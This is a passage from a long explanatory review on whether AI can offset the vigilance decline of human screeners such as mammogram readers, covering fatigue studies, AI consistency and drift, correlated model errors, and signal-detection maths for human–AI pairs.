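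The fake threats may help screeners stay alert. They make targets more common, and the software immediately shows the screener whether she has found or missed one. Such feedback reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments. A radiologist may wait weeks to learn whether a woman she recalled had cancer, and years to learn that she missed a cancer.

### Long days, lost sleep and hurry

A break resets time on task but not fatigue from the rest of the day. A radiologist can be on the first case of a session in the tenth hour of a shift. She may also have slept badly, or have too many cases to finish before she goes home. Each of these could lower her performance without any vigilance decrement.

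Taylor-Phillips and Stinton review several experiments on long workdays. In one, Krupinski and colleagues asked 40 radiologists and trainees to look for fractures in 60 cases, once before a day's work and once after. Their area under the curve fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This measure is the probability that a reader will rate a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. Like d′, it does not depend on the reader's threshold. A day's work therefore appears to reduce discriminability, whereas a few hours of reading mammograms did not measurably reduce it.

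Experience may protect against some of this decline. When the same group tested how well doctors detected lung nodules, trainees' accuracy fell from 79% to 75% after a day's work, but qualified radiologists' accuracy did not fall. In a third experiment, radiologists who had worked for eight hours detected major fractures as well as those who had not.

Lost sleep appears to reduce accuracy more than a day's work does. Hanna and colleagues tested 12 radiologists and trainees during the day and again on the morning after a night shift. Their accuracy score fell from 0.926 to 0.806, more than three times the drop that Krupinski's readers showed after a day's work, though the two groups looked at different images.

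Errors also rise late in real shifts. Ten trainee radiologists working shifts of more than ten hours made major errors in 2% of the reports they wrote in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major errors in longer shifts, in busier shifts and towards the end of a shift. These results are observational, and patients scanned late in a shift may be harder to diagnose.

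In colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer), the evidence for fatigue has weakened as studies have grown. According to NEJM Journal Watch, earlier reports found that doctors detected fewer adenomas in the afternoon or on busier days, but most of these reports covered few doctors and few procedures. *Endoscopist Fatigue Estimates and Colonoscopic Adenoma Detection in a Large Community-Based Setting* (Lee, Jensen and colleagues, 2017) examined 259,064 procedures by 126 specialists, including 76,445 colonoscopies for screening or follow-up. The odds of finding an adenoma were about the same in the afternoon as in the morning (odds ratio 0.99, 95% interval 0.96 to 1.03). They were also about the same whether a doctor had already done many procedures that day or was doing the first. However, the median was six procedures a day, so the study is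 weak evidence about exhausting days.

Time of day also had a slight effect on how often English mammogram readers recalled women, but not on how many cancers they found. The odds of a recall were 7% higher in the evening than during the rest of the day and night.

### Why work may differ from the laboratory

Control over the pace is probably the most important difference. A reader in England takes a median of 36 seconds per woman but an average of 69, because a few difficult cases take far longer. A screener with a queue of bags has less freedom to slow down for a difficult one.

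Test readings by radiologists show a similar pattern. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, re-analysed six laboratory studies. The hit rate fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 chest CT scans. The CT images scrolled past at a fixed speed, so readers could not slow down for a difficult one. Over 60 bone X-rays, the hit rate barely changed and false alarms dropped by 27 points. The mammography sets were shorter, and neither showed a reliable decline. The hit rate rose by 15 points over 27 cases, perhaps because readers were getting used to the test.

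These studies differ in too many ways to prove that pacing made the difference. A decline can also start sooner when each case contains more to look at. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, mammogram readers learning to read a fast form of breast MRI, which has more images per scan than a mammogram, tended to become less accurate when they read more than 50 scans in a batch.

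Letting people choose their breaks may prevent a decline, since they can stop before they get too tired. It may also hide one, since tired people drop out of the data. A 2020 simulation by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, suggests that this dropout does not fully explain the absence of a decline. Professional screeners who worked for 60 minutes without a break performed as well at the end as at the start, and as well as those who rested every 20 minutes, although they felt more distressed. In the airport trial, screeners said the work became difficult after about 39 minutes on average, and most thought the best session length was around half an hour.

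Real stakes are the least convincing of the three explanations, even though radiologists perform differently in tests than in the clinic and a missed cancer matters more than a missed skip of a pointer. The stakes were high for wartime radar crews too, yet their performance declined within 30 to 45 minutes. Radar work does not always produce a decline, however. A later study of 16 North American air-defence operators found none when researchers mixed simulated aircraft into the live radar picture.

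### How much decline there is to offset

Professionals who read mammograms decline somewhere between not at all and modestly during a session. On the English estimates, a single reader misses about 3.0 cancers per 1,000 women at the start of a session and 3.7 by the 200th case. An AI system that removed the whole decline would prevent 0.7 missed cancers per 1,000 women at the end of the longest sessions, and fewer on average, because readers see most women earlier than that. It would not find the 3.0 per 1,000 that the reader misses while fresh. Finding some of those would be augmentation, which would be equally useful throughout the session.

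Individual differences are also large compared with the effects of time. In the airport trial, differences between screeners explained over five times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined.

If the decline is mostly due to a stricter threshold for recalling patients, reversing it would help readers find more cancers but also cause more false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest that software that marks suspicious areas could also increase needless recalls, by interrupting readers with false prompts.

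Long days, night shifts and heavy workloads impair professionals more than a long session does, so they leave more decline for a machine to offset. A trial that records only a case's position in the session would miss most of this decline, because it would count both a reader starting a session at the end of a night shift and one who has just arrived at work as fresh.

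## In what sense an AI system is consistent

The argument's second premise, that the AI's detection does not fall with time on task, looks like the safest of the five. The design of software that reads mammograms almost guarantees it. But people may mean any of four things when they call an AI system consistent, and a system can be consistent in the first sense without being consistent in the other three.

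| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No decline with time on task | The thousandth case of the day gets as good a reading as the first |
| Repeatability | The same input always gets the same answer |
| Even accuracy | The hit rate is the same for every kind of target |
| Stability | Accuracy stays the same over months and years of use |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "consistency" only for repeatability and treats the ability to cope with changed conditions separately.

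### Time on task for a classifier and for an agent

Google's mammography system takes the four standard X-ray images of one woman and returns a decision about her. The calculation uses nothing from earlier cases, so the decision is the same whether she is the first woman of the day or the ten-thousandth. An image classifier of this kind therefore does not lose accuracy over a long session, as a human reader can.

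A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using everything in its input for each one. As an agent built on such a model works, its input fills up with its own earlier steps and their results, so its late steps are based on different input than its early ones.

Longer inputs can lower a language model's accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question about them. Accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% across five models, even when the models could still recite the facts. Adding blank space instead of text also lowered accuracy. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, one small model copied out 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

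*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that length is the cause. Four of the five small models it tested could still look up a fact 97–100% of the time when the added text was neutral, though only one of them was tested on inputs longer than 4,000 tokens. A single statement that contradicted the fact made the loss of accuracy 9 to 110 times larger. The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, because Du's models could also still look things up but failed to solve the problem afterwards.

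Longer tasks can lower accuracy too. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The best model in this experiment was almost perfect on the first turn, but after 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes. A constant error rate of 5% per turn could explain that result. However, accuracy on individual turns also fell, and models made more new mistakes when the researchers inserted more mistakes into the record of earlier turns. Accuracy therefore declined with time on task, though not because of fatigue. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps.

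Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long tasks to 44% in the last third. The tasks were artificial, and most of the nine models tested were old. Agents rarely recovered from errors, so part of the fall may come from early mistakes carried forward rather than worse work later. Shortening the agents' record of their earlier steps made the decline steeper. Evidence from a newer model also favours a long record. Throughout 12-hour runs in *EdgeBench* (2026), a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that could take in a million tokens stayed 4 to 6 points ahead of one limited to 200,000.

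Agents may also put in less work as time passes. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), four large open models gave up or gave uncertain wrong answers long before they reached their input limit, and failed more often as unsuccessful searches piled up. In *Humanize MLE Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build machine-learning programs for six hours. The agents' responses were 30–45% shorter in hours 3 to 5 than in the first two hours. When two agents took turns, each starting with an empty record, responses kept 86% of their length, compared with 61% for agents working alone. This resembles the effect of a break on a human observer. But response length does not measure accuracy, and an agent may write less because there is less left to improve.

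### Different answers to the same case

Language models normally pick each token partly at random. Setting the temperature parameter to zero makes the model always take the most probable token, which should make its answers repeatable. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) explains why they often aren't. Computer chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and a provider may send the same request to different hardware. If these differences change an early token, everything after it can change too.

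Overall scores can vary little from run to run. Six zero-temperature runs of the same 1,540-question test in *MemCode* (2026) differed by at most 0.84 percentage points. The variation tends to be larger for agents, which take many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each agent ten times with identical settings and found substantial differences in the share of tasks it completed, even at zero temperature. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that randomness accounts for a larger share of models' total error when the models reason for longer.

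An AI system's overall score can also stay steady while many of its decisions change. People often put many cases into one request to save money, so the model reads the other cases before it judges each one. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) regrouped the same 2,000 items into new random batches of 25. On two tasks, spotting harmful comments and grading short answers, this changed 11–22% of small models' decisions, while the area under the curve stayed within about 0.03 of its value when the models saw items one at a time. One student's correct answer got full marks alone and in one batch, but only partial marks in two others. Among somewhat larger models, 6–15% of decisions changed.

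Of these tasks, the closest to watching for rare targets is picking out the few relevant studies for a literature review. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) compared judging abstracts one at a time with judging them in batches of 20. Batching changed 6–27% of decisions by Llama 3.3 and 1–14% of those by GPT-5-mini. In reviews where fewer than one abstract in five was relevant, batching made Llama accept more abstracts. In the one review where about half were relevant, batching lowered the share it accepted by 25 percentage points. Llama's decision threshold therefore seems to depend on the surrounding cases, as a person's does, but in the opposite direction, since people become stricter when targets are rare.

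Hida and his colleagues also cite Fagerberg and colleagues' finding that GPT-5-mini's hit rate holds steady in batches of up to 150 or 200 abstracts and then drops sharply. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but starting a new request would end it. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) found that six of eight models kept their accuracy when they classified up to 100 tweets at once, though the labels of individual tweets may have changed even where average accuracy did not.

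### Accuracy over months of use

An image classifier avoids most of these problems, but its behaviour can change when the images change. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's system at 12 sites in London in the winter of 2023–24, without showing its results to the radiologists. They had set its threshold using images from about 2016. After two weeks, they found that it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

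The system could still tell cancers from healthy tissue as well as before. Its area under the curve was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, although the new ones included only 73 cancers. The scores had shifted relative to the threshold, and when the researchers made the threshold stricter, the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer equipment was probably one cause. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of X-ray machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

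Human mammogram readers' thresholds also seem to shift while their discriminability stays the same, but a short break partly resets the thresholds. The software's threshold in effect shifts when the hospital buys a new machine, and it stays wrong until someone notices.

A change in an AI system's performance can take a long time to notice. A rise in recalls shows up within weeks, but Kelly and his colleagues estimate that measuring a hit rate to within 5 percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. That would take two to three months at the rate of their London study, and about two years for a group that makes up a tenth of the women.

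Software can also stop running. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened to two of the 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic developed in-house. Images stopped reaching one algorithm because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, and the other because the clinic had changed its technical systems. Staff found out because they received weekly counts of runs, which had fallen to zero. If software that only flags suspicious mammograms stopped in this way, the radiologist might assume that the unflagged mammograms were normal.

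Many hospitals may lack such checks. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. Giving the AI more independence makes monitoring harder. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that once radiologists stop reporting the images, hospitals can no longer find errors by comparing the AI's reports with theirs, and suggests that radiologists keep reporting a random sample.

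How often accuracy falls after deployment is unclear. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Vela and colleagues, who found a decline over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but it warns that this is not an estimate for clinical tools. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, a study of ultrasound images of breast masses, some models still performed well after a software update and others did not.

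### Misses that fall on one kind of case

A classifier can also be steady on average but much better at some cases than others. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system recalled 7.1% of women attending their first screening, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader. Among women who had been screened before, it recalled more than the readers. A likely reason is that radiologists can compare a woman's images with her earlier ones, while the system uses only the four current images.

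The cancers that AI and people miss also differ somewhat. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* compared 210 cancers missed by AI with 154 missed by human readers. Calcifications (small calcium deposits) made up 18% of the AI's misses and 27% of the humans'. Masses made up about 41% of both. Reviewers rated 26% of the human misses as very visible in retrospect, compared with 17% of the AI's, which would fit occasional lapses of attention. These percentages are shares of the misses, so they don't measure how often either one misses a calcification. Some studies report more striking patterns, but from very few cases. In one reviewed in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, six of the seven cancers the AI missed were star-shaped masses in dense breasts.

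An extreme example shows why the pattern of misses matters. Suppose that 20 of every 100 cancers belong to one faint subtype. The AI misses all 20 and finds the other 80, so its hit rate is a constant 80%. A human reader also finds 80%, but her misses are scattered at random. Each then reads all the images again and gets credit for any cancer found in either reading.

| | Faint subtype found (of 20) | Other cancers found (of 80) | Total after one reading | Total after two readings |
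|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Human | 16 | 64 | 80 | 96 |

Running the AI again finds none of the cancers it missed, because it gives the same wrong answers. If a woman has the faint subtype, the AI will never find her cancer, however many times it reads her images, while the human has an 80% chance of finding it on each reading. Real readers fall somewhere between these two rows, since some cancers are hard for everyone to find. A second human reading would also add false alarms.

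Language models' answers vary, but how much they gain from a second attempt depends on the model. *Unsatz* (2026) tested agents on scientific discovery in 80 artificial worlds. With new random noise in the data, agents built on GPT and Claude, the two strongest, solved 30% of the worlds they had failed the first time, while agents built on DeepSeek and Gemini solved 6%. Most failures therefore recurred, even though the runs were not identical.

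### Replacing the human with a second model

If running the same AI twice recovers so little, a hospital could use a different AI as the second reader. Neither would tire, but the second would help only where it caught what the first missed, and the evidence on language models suggests that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they improve. So the most accurate model available, if used as a checker, may miss the same mistakes that the model it checks tends to make.

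*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research. Surprising events also raise the correlation, because they push everyone's forecasts wrong in the same direction.

Taking a majority vote among models does not solve the problem. On the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right 98.4% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Shared errors are probably only part of the reason the vote did badly, since weaker models can also outvote the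 best one.

These studies tested language models on text, so they don't show how often two mammogram classifiers miss the same cancers. In the earlier example, suppose a second AI also finds 80 of the 100 cancers, and the first AI missed 15 of the 20 that it misses. Together the two AIs find 85. The first AI and the human with scattered misses find 96, or 92 if fatigue cuts her hit rate to 60%. The second AI would be the better partner only if her hit rate fell below 25%, though her advantage shrinks if she also tends to miss the faint subtype.

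## When two imperfect detectors together beat the better one

How much an AI can offset the decline in a tiring human's performance depends on how often both miss the same targets and on the rule for combining their judgements.

### Reporting a target if either member does

The simplest rule reports a target whenever the human or the AI reports one, so the pair misses a target only if both of them miss it. Suppose that their misses are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to miss the targets the human missed than any others. The two miss rates then multiply:

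pair's miss rate = human's miss rate × AI's miss rate

Suppose a human finds 85% of targets when fresh and 70% when tired, and an AI always finds 80%. The pair misses 15% × 20% = 3% of targets when the human is fresh and 30% × 20% = 6% when the human is tired, so its hit rate falls from 97% to 94%. This drop of 3 percentage points is the human's 15-point drop multiplied by the AI's 20% miss rate.

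Both figures get worse when the human and the AI tend to miss the same targets. The extra targets that a tired human misses might be mostly hard cases, which the AI is also more likely to miss. If the AI misses half of those extra targets, the pair's hit rate falls by 7.5 points instead of 3.

The rule also raises the false alarm rate. If the human's rate is 5%, the AI's is 10%, and these errors are also independent, the pair's rate is 1 − (95% × 90%) = 14.5%. With a prevalence of 1%, 10,000 cases would give these results.

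| | Targets found (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human alone | 85 | 495 | 15% |
| Tired human alone | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| AI alone | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| Pair, human fresh | 97 | 1,436 | 6% |
| Pair, human tired | 94 | 1,436 | 6% |

Much of the pair's higher hit rate comes from reporting more cases. By the usual d′ formula, a fresh human who lowered her threshold until her false alarm rate was 14.5% would find about 95 of the 100 targets without any AI, so the AI adds only 2. A tired human who did the same would find 87, so the AI adds 7. On these figures, the AI helps more late in the session than early.

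This example assumes that fatigue makes the human worse at telling targets from non-targets. If her threshold has become stricter instead, as seems to happen with mammogram readers, her false alarms fall along with her hits. The pair still loses 3 targets, but its false alarm rate drops from 14.5% to 11.4%.

The opposite rule reports a target only if both members do. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both do, it is 83.1%. Two flags could therefore justify treatment when one might not. However, a hospital that treated only patients with two flags would miss 51% of the people who are ill.

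The 83.1% also assumes that the doctor and the AI make errors independently. If the AI also flags one in five of the healthy people the doctor wrongly flags, instead of one in a hundred, the chance that a person flagged by both is ill falls to 20%.

### A human who reviews the AI's output

Few organisations would accept 1,436 false alarms to find 97 targets, so in practice a human usually decides which alerts to act on. The pair's hit rate then has two parts:

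pair's hit rate = (AI's hit rate × share of correct alerts accepted) + (AI's miss rate × catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of the AI's misses that the human finds. If the AI finds 80% of targets and she accepts all its correct alerts, the pair finds 80% plus a fifth of the catch rate. For the pair to beat the 85% she finds alone when fresh, she has to catch more than 25% of the AI's misses. If she dismisses one correct alert in ten, the 80% falls to 72% and she has to catch more than 65% of the misses.

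| Correct alerts dismissed | Catch rate needed to beat the fresh human (85%) | Catch rate needed to beat the AI (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 25% | anything above 0% |
| 1 in 20 | over 45% | over 20% |
| 1 in 10 | over 65% | over 40% |
| 1 in 5 | impossible | over 80% |

Someone who finds 85% of targets on her own might still catch fewer than 25% of those the AI leaves unmarked, because the lack of an alert can sway her. If she judged every case as she would without the AI, the pair's hit rate would be her own 85%, so the AI can help only by changing her decisions, and it can also change them for the worse. On the 80 targets in 100 that the AI marks, its alerts could raise her hit rate from 85% to 100%, a gain of 12 targets. On the 20 it leaves unmarked, the lack of an alert could lower her hit rate from 85% to 25%, a loss of 12. The pair would then find 85 targets, the same number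 she would find alone.

Some targets are also hard for both the human and the AI. A human who finds 85% of targets overall might find 95% of those the AI finds but only 45% of those it misses, even if the AI had no influence on her attention. The pair would still find more targets than she does alone if she accepts every correct alert, but not if she dismisses one in ten.

A reviewer who dismisses correct alerts is not necessarily careless. In the example with 1% prevalence, the AI raises 1,070 alerts, of which 80 are correct, and the reviewer's job is to sort them. If she rejects four in five false alerts and wrongly reports 5% of the healthy cases the AI left unmarked, the pair's false alarm rate is 6.5%, less than half the rate under the either-member rule. If she accepted every alert, the rate would be at least 10%.

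Fatigue can affect both parts of the formula. With this AI, a drop of 10 percentage points in the share of correct alerts the human accepts lowers the pair's hit rate by 8 points, while the same drop in the share of AI misses the human catches lowers it by only 2. But the human can raise the pair's hit rate above the AI's own 80% only by catching targets the AI missed.

A more accurate AI makes complementarity harder to achieve because it leaves the reviewer fewer misses to catch. If the AI finds 95% of targets, a reviewer who dismisses one correct alert in ten loses 9.5 percentage points and could regain at most 5 by catching every miss. The pair would then find fewer targets than the AI alone, though it might still raise fewer false alarms. People may also check less closely when a machine is usually right.

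### The best possible weighting

A yes or no leaves out how suspicious each member was. A pair can do better by combining the strength of the two members' evidence, giving more weight to the more reliable member. If the pair does this perfectly, its discriminability is

d′² = (h² + a² − 2rha) / (1 − r²)

where h is the human's d′, a is the AI's, and r is the correlation between their errors. An r of 0 means that an image which looks misleadingly suspicious to the human is no more likely than any other to look suspicious to the AI. As r rises, the same images tend to mislead both.

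Suppose the human's d′ falls from 2.0 to 1.5 while the AI's stays at 1.8. The table shows the hit rate each detector would achieve at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| | d′ at start | d′ when the human is tired | Hit rate at start | Hit rate when the human is tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 2.00 | 1.50 | 64% | 44% |
| AI alone | 1.80 | 1.80 | 56% | 56% |
| Pair, r = 0 | 2.69 | 2.34 | 85% | 76% |
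| Pair, r = 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 71% | 61% |

The pair beats its better member throughout, even at the higher correlation. Its hit rate also falls throughout, but by about half as much as the human's. Shared errors mostly lower the pair's overall performance. At r = 0.5, adding the tired human still raises the hit rate 5 points above the AI's alone, compared with 20 points at r = 0.

If fatigue only makes her judgements more random, her errors should also become less correlated with the AI's. A correlation that starts at 0.5 would fall to about 0.38 by the time her d′ reached 1.5. The pair's d′ would then be 2.01, compared with 1.93 if the correlation had stayed at 0.5, so the lower correlation would partly offset her loss of accuracy.

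An ideally weighted pair should lose no accuracy when a reader adopts a stricter threshold, because the weighting uses her evidence rather than her verdict. The English and Norwegian mammogram readers seemed to keep the same d′ while their hit rates drifted down. If so, a system that collected a suspicion score for every woman could in principle remove the drift. But the scores would have to keep the same meaning throughout the session, and a reader who grows reluctant to recall women may also start giving lower scores.

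Small groups of people can come fairly close to this ideal. Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, had eight people judge screens of nine gauges, alone and in groups, and compared them with Sorkin and Dai's mathematical model of an ideal group. Groups did worse when their members' information was correlated, as the model predicts. Groups of two were relatively efficient, and groups gave more weight to members with more reliable information. People seem to do less well with machines. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) modelled several ways of combining two judgements, and people with an automated aid performed closest to the least efficient ones.

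### Pairs who share their confidence

To weight two people's judgments ideally, a pair needs to know each person's evidence and how reliable it is, which people rarely state. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested what pairs of people communicate to each other. Each person saw two displays of six striped patches for 85 milliseconds each and said which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer.

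The results fitted a model in which the two share only their confidence, meaning the strength of their evidence relative to its noise, and go with whoever is more confident. This amounts to adding two quantities that each contain one unit of noise. The signals add up to h + a, but independent noise adds up to only √2, so the pair's sensitivity is

(h + a) / √2

Bahrami and colleagues measured sensitivity by how steeply a person's answers changed with the contrast. This slope is proportional to d′, so the same formula applies. The formula gives the less sensitive member's noise as much weight as the other's, which does little harm if the two are similarly sensitive. But the pair does worse than its better member if the weaker member's sensitivity is less than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the stronger member's.

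In the first experiment, the two members of each of the 15 pairs had similar sensitivities, and the pairs did better than their better members. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to one person's display on some trials, which resembles an unannounced decline. The benefit disappeared when only one person had the noise, and most pairs below the 40% mark did worse than their better member alone.

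For the tiring human and the AI with a d′ of 1.8, the formula gives a combined d′ of 2.69 at the start and 2.33 at the end, almost the same as ideal weighting. Her d′ would have to fall below 0.75 before the pair did worse than the AI alone. Correlated errors raise this break-even point. At r = 0.5, the noise adds up to √3 instead of √2, and she needs a d′ of 1.32, or 73% of the AI's, to break even. At her final d′ of 1.5 she would still help, but the pair's 1.91 is only slightly better than the AI's 1.80.

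This assumes that her confidence falls as her evidence gets worse. If she instead stays as confident as when she was fresh, and her errors are independent of the AI's, the pair still reaches a d′ of 2.28 when her own is 1.5. When hers is 1.0, the pair reaches only 1.70, which is worse than the AI alone. It would reach 1.98 if her confidence had fallen with her evidence. Misleading confidence can also hurt pairs of people. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* cites studies by Koriat in which people kept relying on confidence when it pointed to the wrong answer, and two people did worse than one.

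A human and a piece of software may not be able to share confidence. In Bahrami's third experiment, people could tell each other only their choices, and the pairs no longer outperformed their better members, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial. A radiologist is in much the same position when software marks a region without giving a confidence level. In the fourth experiment, pairs who could talk still benefited even though they never learned the correct answers, which is encouraging for screening, where feedback is slow.

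### When a second human or a second AI would help more

A hospital that can afford two readings has to decide who should do the second one. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared human–machine pairs with pairs of humans and pairs of machines. In the study, 145 people and five image classifiers identified everyday objects in 4,800 distorted pictures without seeing each other's answers. A statistical model then combined each pair's answers.

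The correlation was about 0.4 between a human and a machine, about 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A mixed pair could therefore beat two humans even if the machine was less accurate than a human, and could beat two machines even if each was more accurate than the human. Steyvers and colleagues call this complementarity, but it is a different standard from beating the pair's better member.

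Their formula for a mixed pair is equivalent to the formula for ideal weighting. If we use their correlations and assume that two paired humans, or two paired AIs, have equal ability, the formula gives the following values of d′.

| | Human's d′ is 2.0 | Human's d′ is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 2.17 | 1.63 |
| Human and AI (AI's d′ is 1.8) | 2.28 | 1.99 |
| Two AIs | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The mixed pair is best in both columns, but it barely beats two AIs when the human is tired. If the human's d′ fell below about 1.41, or 79% of the AI's, a second AI would be the better partner. In the experiments, too, a mixed pair was best only within a fairly narrow band, where the human and the machine were about equally accurate. Fatigue during a shift could push a pair out of that band, and so could a software update that improved the AI.

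These correlations come from pictures of cats, cars and ovens, and those for mammograms could be quite different. The results also depend on software that combines the two members' judgments. When the pictures were most distorted, the mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time if this software used both members' confidence and 67.4% if it used only their answers. A radiologist who looks at an alert and then decides for herself has no such software to weigh her opinion against the detector's.

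### Counting the same evidence twice

People who combine the judgements themselves may not notice when the AI's judgement repeats information they already have. A radiologist sees a shadow, the software marks the same shadow, and she takes the mark as independent confirmation. Economists call this correlation neglect. It matters most when targets are rare. In the rare-disease example, the chance of illness is 83.1% after two independent flags, but only 6.5% if the second flag just repeats the first.

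Amin and colleagues model a person who makes this mistake. The person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging some of the available cues. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error, measures how reliable each estimate is. The person knows how precise both estimates are but treats them as independent.

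If the overlap is below one half, the AI's advice always improves her estimate, however weak the AI is. Above one half, it helps only if the AI is good enough:

AI's precision > (prior precision + human's precision) × (2 × overlap − 1)

The prior precision represents what anyone would know before seeing a cue. A weak AI with a large overlap makes her worse, because she double-counts the shared cues and gains few new ones. For the pair to beat both members, the overlap must also be below a second limit:

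overlap < ½ + human's precision / (2 × (prior precision + human's precision))

Suppose the prior and the human both have precision 1, and the human doesn't allow correctly for her overlap with the AI. At 60% overlap, she does worse with the AI than without it if the AI's precision is below 0.4. The pair does best when the AI's precision is between 0.4 and about 1.2, and above that the AI does better alone. When the overlap is more than 75%, the pair never does best. If people keep making this mistake while AI improves, the AI alone eventually does best at any overlap. A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse with the AI than without it.

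In this model, fatigue lowers a person's precision but also reduces her overlap with the AI. If she takes in half as many cues, both halve, and more of what the AI offers is new to her. With an AI precision of 1 and an initial overlap of 60%, the human's average squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.67, while the pair's rises only from 0.467 to 0.496. The AI makes up for most of her decline, but by the end she adds almost nothing to the AI, whose own error is 0.50 throughout.

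The model is purely theoretical, and its continuous estimates only roughly represent the yes-or-no decision to recall a woman. But it suggests a different goal for people who build these systems. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what humans miss, and Steyvers and colleagues similarly want advice that is as independent of human judgement as possible. An AI with a slightly lower hit rate could then be more useful if it found more of the cancers that tired radiologists overlook.

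## What experiments on joint human–AI decisions have found

The argument's fifth premise is that a human–AI pair combines its two judgements so that the correct one usually prevails. In theory, the pair can do better than either member alone, even when the human is tired. In experiments where a person sees the AI's answer and then decides, the pair usually does better than the human alone, but on average it does worse than the better of the two alone.

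### The pooled result of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept only those that measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

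The researchers used Hedges' g to compare such different tasks. It divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual participants' scores. If scores usually vary by about 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

On average, the pairs scored 0.23 below their better member (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07) and 0.64 above the human alone (0.53 to 0.74). The gain over the human may be overstated, because the pattern of results suggests that experiments without such a gain were less likely to be published. There was no sign of this bias in the comparison with the better member.

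| Comparisons | Number | Pair against its better member (g) | Pair against the human alone (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| AI better than the human | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| Human better than the AI | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Decisions | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creating content | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |
| Decisions between two options | 132 | −0.53 | +0.56 |
| Tasks with images | 164 | +0.07 | +0.84 |

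The gain for creating content is small enough that it could be due to chance, but it differs significantly from the loss for decisions. Watching for rare targets usually means making a yes-or-no decision about an image, and the table's results for these two features conflict. Human–AI pairs did badly on decisions with two options, but on images they did about as well as the better of the two working alone.

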